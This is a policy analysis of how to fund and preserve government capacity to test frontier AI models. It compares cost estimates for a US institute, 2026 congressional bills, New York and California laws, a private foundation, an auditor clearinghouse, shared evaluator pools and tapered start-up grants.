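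The legislature could follow the NRC's approach and charge each developer a service fee for tests of its own models, plus an annual fee based on revenue. It could also let the regulator keep a reserve, as the FDA does. A reserve covering ten weeks of an $84 million budget would hold about $16 million. That would replace one developer's share for a year if all developers paid equally, but only about half of developer A's share if fees were based on revenue.

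## Proposals for making AI oversight capacity last

An AI oversight body can lose its funding, legal standing, skilled staff or independence without losing the others, and most current proposals address only one or two of these. In the United States, any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### What a fully staffed US institute would cost

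The $84 million in the levy example is IFP's estimate of the funding the US institute would need to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies such as the UK institute, and costed two versions.

A "limited" institute, with $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and check new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. An "equipped" one, with $84 million a year, would test more often and more widely. It could also work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and help set up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

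For the equipped version, IFP allocates $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running them and tracking AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing findings and shaping international standards, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. These add up to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing make up the other $32 million. The table splits both totals using IFP's percentages.

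| Annual cost | Limited | Equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including benefits and internal support | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overheads | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |
| Approximate number of staff | 57 | 185 |

Pay affects the total cost most. IFP assumes that everyone earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies this by about 1.8 to get the full cost of an employee. It acknowledges that this salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. If average pay were $270,000, the midpoint of METR's advertised range, and other costs rose in proportion, the equipped institute would cost about $116 million. Tripling spending on computing would add only $11 million.

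IFP's most doubtful assumption is that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let engineers write them first and then move to other work. Tests of advanced models have tended to go out of date much faster. If that continues, the institute would have to keep those engineers writing new tests and hire others for the work IFP hopes to move them to. Thirty more people would cost about $14 million a year.

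IFP's estimate also depends on the Energy and Homeland Security departments sharing the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and on industry doing most tests of general ability. The estimate does not include the new duties in the bills described below.

IFP adds that the institute would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to how much the institute needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

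### Putting the institute in law

Three proposals from 2026 would write the US institute into law, the form of protection most clearly associated with longer survival. They would permit very different amounts of funding. The last column uses IFP's cost per person.

| Proposal | Money authorised | When it ends | People it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million, for 2027 only | Six years after the bill becomes law | 22 |
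| Bill that the House Science Committee approved in June | $20 million a year | Authorised funding ends after 2032 | 44 |
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Authorised funding ends after 2029 | 220 |

These sums are ceilings that Congress could ignore when it votes the actual money. In committee, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the second bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount, Roll Call reported. IFP estimates that $20 million would not pay for even the limited institute.

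The $100 million draft has the opposite problem, because the institute would struggle to hire fast enough. To grow from 22 people to 220 in three years, it would have to recruit about 80 a year if 15% of staff left each year. The US Digital Service, a better-known employer, hired only 23 technologists during the 2023 drive. Much of the money would probably go to contractors at first, and the authorised funding would run out around the time the recruits had learned the job.

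The draft does include measures to make hiring easier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the institute could pay critical technical experts more than the general federal scale allows and charge fees to large developers and their auditors. Obernolte's committee bill caps the number of such experts, and he withdrew an amendment to lift the cap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would only extend an existing temporary power to hire them, from five years to seven.

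The same bill would bar every federal, state and local agency from using what a company shares with the institute to regulate that company. This should make developers more willing to share models. But if a test uncovered a dangerous flaw, a regulator could not act on the information the company had supplied.

None of the three proposals does much for independence. The American Leadership in AI Act would make the director of NIST, or someone the director chooses, head of the institute, much like the stopgap arrangement since July. The discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the head, and its appointment clause sets no fixed term. The American Leadership bill does give staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity, which an evaluator could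 use if pressured to change a result. It also requires an annual report on the institute's budget, goals and performance measures, but the report need not include test results.

The case against legislating now is that Congress might make a poor design permanent. The discussion draft gives the institute a long list of duties, from detecting AI-generated images to securing data centres, and a small team could spend years on tasks that have become less important since June 2026. An end date, such as the six-year one in the American Leadership bill, would limit that risk but put the institute's jobs in doubt, unless Congress applied it only to the list of duties.

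Progress has been slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. ArentFox Schiff (2026) wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the $100 million draft to pass the House.

### Three bills that would create a regulator

By December the debate had moved beyond voluntary testing. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would at least partly meet these demands. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

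| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan has revised the bipartisan July version, so far without a Republican partner |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approving each advanced model before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
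| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Setting safety standards, blocking releases and limiting how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to build skills inside government. Evaluators who worked at a developer every day would learn how its models behave and could spot problems that a written report leaves out. But placing eight evaluators at each of six developers would cost about $22 million a year at IFP's rate, more than twice the institute's current appropriation. The companies would also get to know the best evaluators and could offer them jobs.

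Evaluators might also come to share the views of the companies that host them. Moving them to a different company every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of their knowledge of a developer's systems each time they moved.

Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, the government would need fewer testers because private organisations would do the testing. Officials would still have to recognise a weak audit, and under MONITOR they would also have to decide whether each model could go on sale. This approval role could help the regulator's budget, because developers waiting for a decision would want the office to be well staffed. Drug companies supported user fees for the same reason, but those fees came with deadlines, which suggest that an AI regulator would also face pressure to decide quickly.

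Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given how fast AI is advancing, but which is a short time for recruiting staff. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028, and CISA's experience suggests that security clearance alone could take up much of that time. A new president would take office four months later, before the regulator had much of a record to defend.

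The bill's sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They describe the bill as a minimum standard that states could add to. Neither of the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

### New York and California

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws differ in how much capacity they create to check what companies submit.

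New York's RAISE Act sets up an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office through assessments, so it has a source of income outside general taxation from the start. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department decides whom to hire, and the office's success will depend on whether a financial regulator can attract people who understand advanced models.

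The design handles funding well and legal standing fairly well. A permanent department can share its lawyers, managers and experience of collecting fees with the office. But only a handful of companies will pay fees, and the office will compete with the federal institute for the same few specialists while paying state salaries.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, directs reports of serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It does not create a team to test models. It includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support independent research, but it provides no money for the cluster, and that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

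Congress could undo some of this work. The Great American AI Act would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could include several states' obligations on frontier developers. The override would end after three years. New York could therefore lose its team in 2027 and have to rebuild it in 2030, just after the federal institute's authorised funding had run out.

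Without an override, several offices would read the same safety frameworks and investigate the same incidents. The draft would cheaply reduce this duplication by letting state attorneys general receive the incident reports and audits that developers must file with the federal government. A state could then spend its own money on a few people who can interpret these filings.

### A foundation to raise private money for NIST

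The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would create a non-profit foundation to support NIST with money from companies, philanthropies and others. It has not passed so far. IFP favours the idea for work that government does badly on its own, such as large fellowship programmes and partnerships with industry, but says appropriations would still have to pay for the institute's core work.

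A foundation could provide money quickly and keep a programme running when a government budget is late, but it would find permanent posts harder to fund. Ten evaluators cost about $3.5 million a year in pay and benefits, so a foundation that spends 4% of its endowment annually would need an endowment of $87.5 million to support them indefinitely. Most donors would be more likely to give for a few years at a time, so the funding would still be temporary.

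Donations also threaten independence. AI developers are among the richest potential donors and have the most to gain from lenient testing. The foundation could refuse their money, but it would then depend on a few philanthropies. The dispute over Horizon's fellows shows that this can quickly lead to an argument about whose view of AI risk the government has adopted. Legislators might also cut the institute's budget because donors were paying, and a private foundation could do little to stop them.

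The Great American AI Act would also limit what temporary fellows from outside government can do. Before a fellow did AI work for an agency, the fellow and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. A donor-funded fellow could probably help write a test but could not decide whether an auditor keeps its licence. This protects public decisions from private sponsors, but it also means that foundation-funded fellows cannot replace permanent officials.

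### A clearinghouse for independent evaluators

Companies currently test their own models or choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer.

Having the clearinghouse assign auditors does the most for their independence. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and can replace it at will. An auditor that finds a serious flaw risks losing the contract to a more lenient rival. If the clearinghouse assigns the work among five accredited firms, the finding does not affect the auditor's chance of getting the next job. The House discussion draft would license auditors but let developers keep hiring their own, so auditors would still have a reason to go easy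 on them.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers will be choosing auditors before Congress has created any system for accrediting them.

A network of private auditors could also preserve skills through a political shock. If a president closed the US institute, accredited firms could hire its evaluators and keep them testing models. The government would lose much of its own ability to judge the results, but it could rebuild that ability more easily if the specialists were still working in the field.

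The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal. If six developers share a $12 million cost equally, each pays $2 million. If one leaves to avoid an unwelcome audit, the other five each pay $2.4 million, and the developer most in need of scrutiny may be the first to leave. A compulsory fee would fix this, but it requires a law that companies have more reason to fight.

Another difficulty is that the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so a president who wanted lenient audits could put pressure on the people who accredit and assign the auditors. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore make sure agencies can at least oversee private auditors.

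Accreditation can also entrench existing methods. Firms that pass the first set of criteria have an interest in keeping those criteria, and a newcomer with a better test may not meet them. The House draft allows the government to revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods are obsolete, but the government would need officials who know the current state of the art to use that power.

### Sharing evaluators between regulators

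Medicine, finance and transport regulators increasingly have to judge AI systems, but few have enough work for a full testing team. If eight regulators each employ one evaluator and 15% of evaluators resign every year, the chance that at least one regulator loses its only specialist in a given year is 73%. A shared pool of eight would lose the same number of people on average, but those who stayed could cover the gap and train the replacement.

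Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a related argument, using British policing as their example. To build a traditional AI tool, a police force had to define the tool's task and measure its errors, so development produced safety evidence. A force can now apply a general-purpose model to a new task by writing a prompt, which makes testing optional, and nobody has to fund it. They recommend a coordinated national infrastructure with enough independence and authority to produce this safety evidence and decide when use is responsible.

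Their analysis also shows the limits of pooling. They argue that results from general-purpose models transfer poorly from one setting to another, so a central team could not test a model once and clear it for every police force and hospital. Each regulator would still need someone who understands local use.

A shared team would also have to ration its time. If the largest regulator always came first, the smaller ones might hire their own people again and pay twice. Charging for the work would help set priorities but would bring back 18F's trouble with unbilled development. The Great American AI Act has a similar problem, because it would create a shared programme for testing AI systems with the national laboratories, which would normally have to charge for their resources.

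Pooling evaluators in a central team also concentrates political risk, because one decision could take them away from every regulator at once. A government could reduce that risk by giving the evaluators permanent posts in their home regulators and having them work together for most of the week. If the central team were then closed, the joint work would end but the evaluators would keep their jobs.

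### Conditions on start-up money

A foundation, or a national government paying for state offices, could attach a retention requirement to its funding that is designed for technical jobs rather than for posts in general. The most useful requirement would be for the recipient to offer evaluators permanent posts before they start to leave.

The funder could also reduce its share gradually. The hypothetical Model Testing Office received 12 million a year for three years, after which the finance ministry faced the full cost at once. The table shows the same 36 million spread over five years.

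| Year | Fixed grant | Government pays | Tapered grant | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 0 | 12 million | 0 |
| 2 | 12 million | 0 | 10 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 12 million | 0 | 7 million | 5 million |
| 4 | 0 | 12 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| 5 | 0 | 12 million | 2 million | 10 million |
| 6 | 0 | 12 million | 0 | 12 million |

If the government keeps the office going, it pays 24 million over the first five years whether or not the grant is tapered. With the tapered grant, its annual payment never rises by more than 3 million from one year to the next, and the office enters the regular budget in year two instead of year four.

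But the government has to commit earlier, before it knows whether the office works. Some governments would refuse the money, as hundreds of police agencies did. Others might keep a bad office open to avoid breaking the terms. The condition could apply to the evaluators instead of the office, letting a government close the office if it moved a working team to a regulator or cybersecurity agency.

Enforcement is difficult because the funder loses most of its influence when it makes the last payment. It could hold back 3 million until a year after the grant ended, and pay it only if an outside reviewer confirmed that the team was still testing models. That might change a close decision, but it would not stop a finance ministry determined to save 12 million a year.
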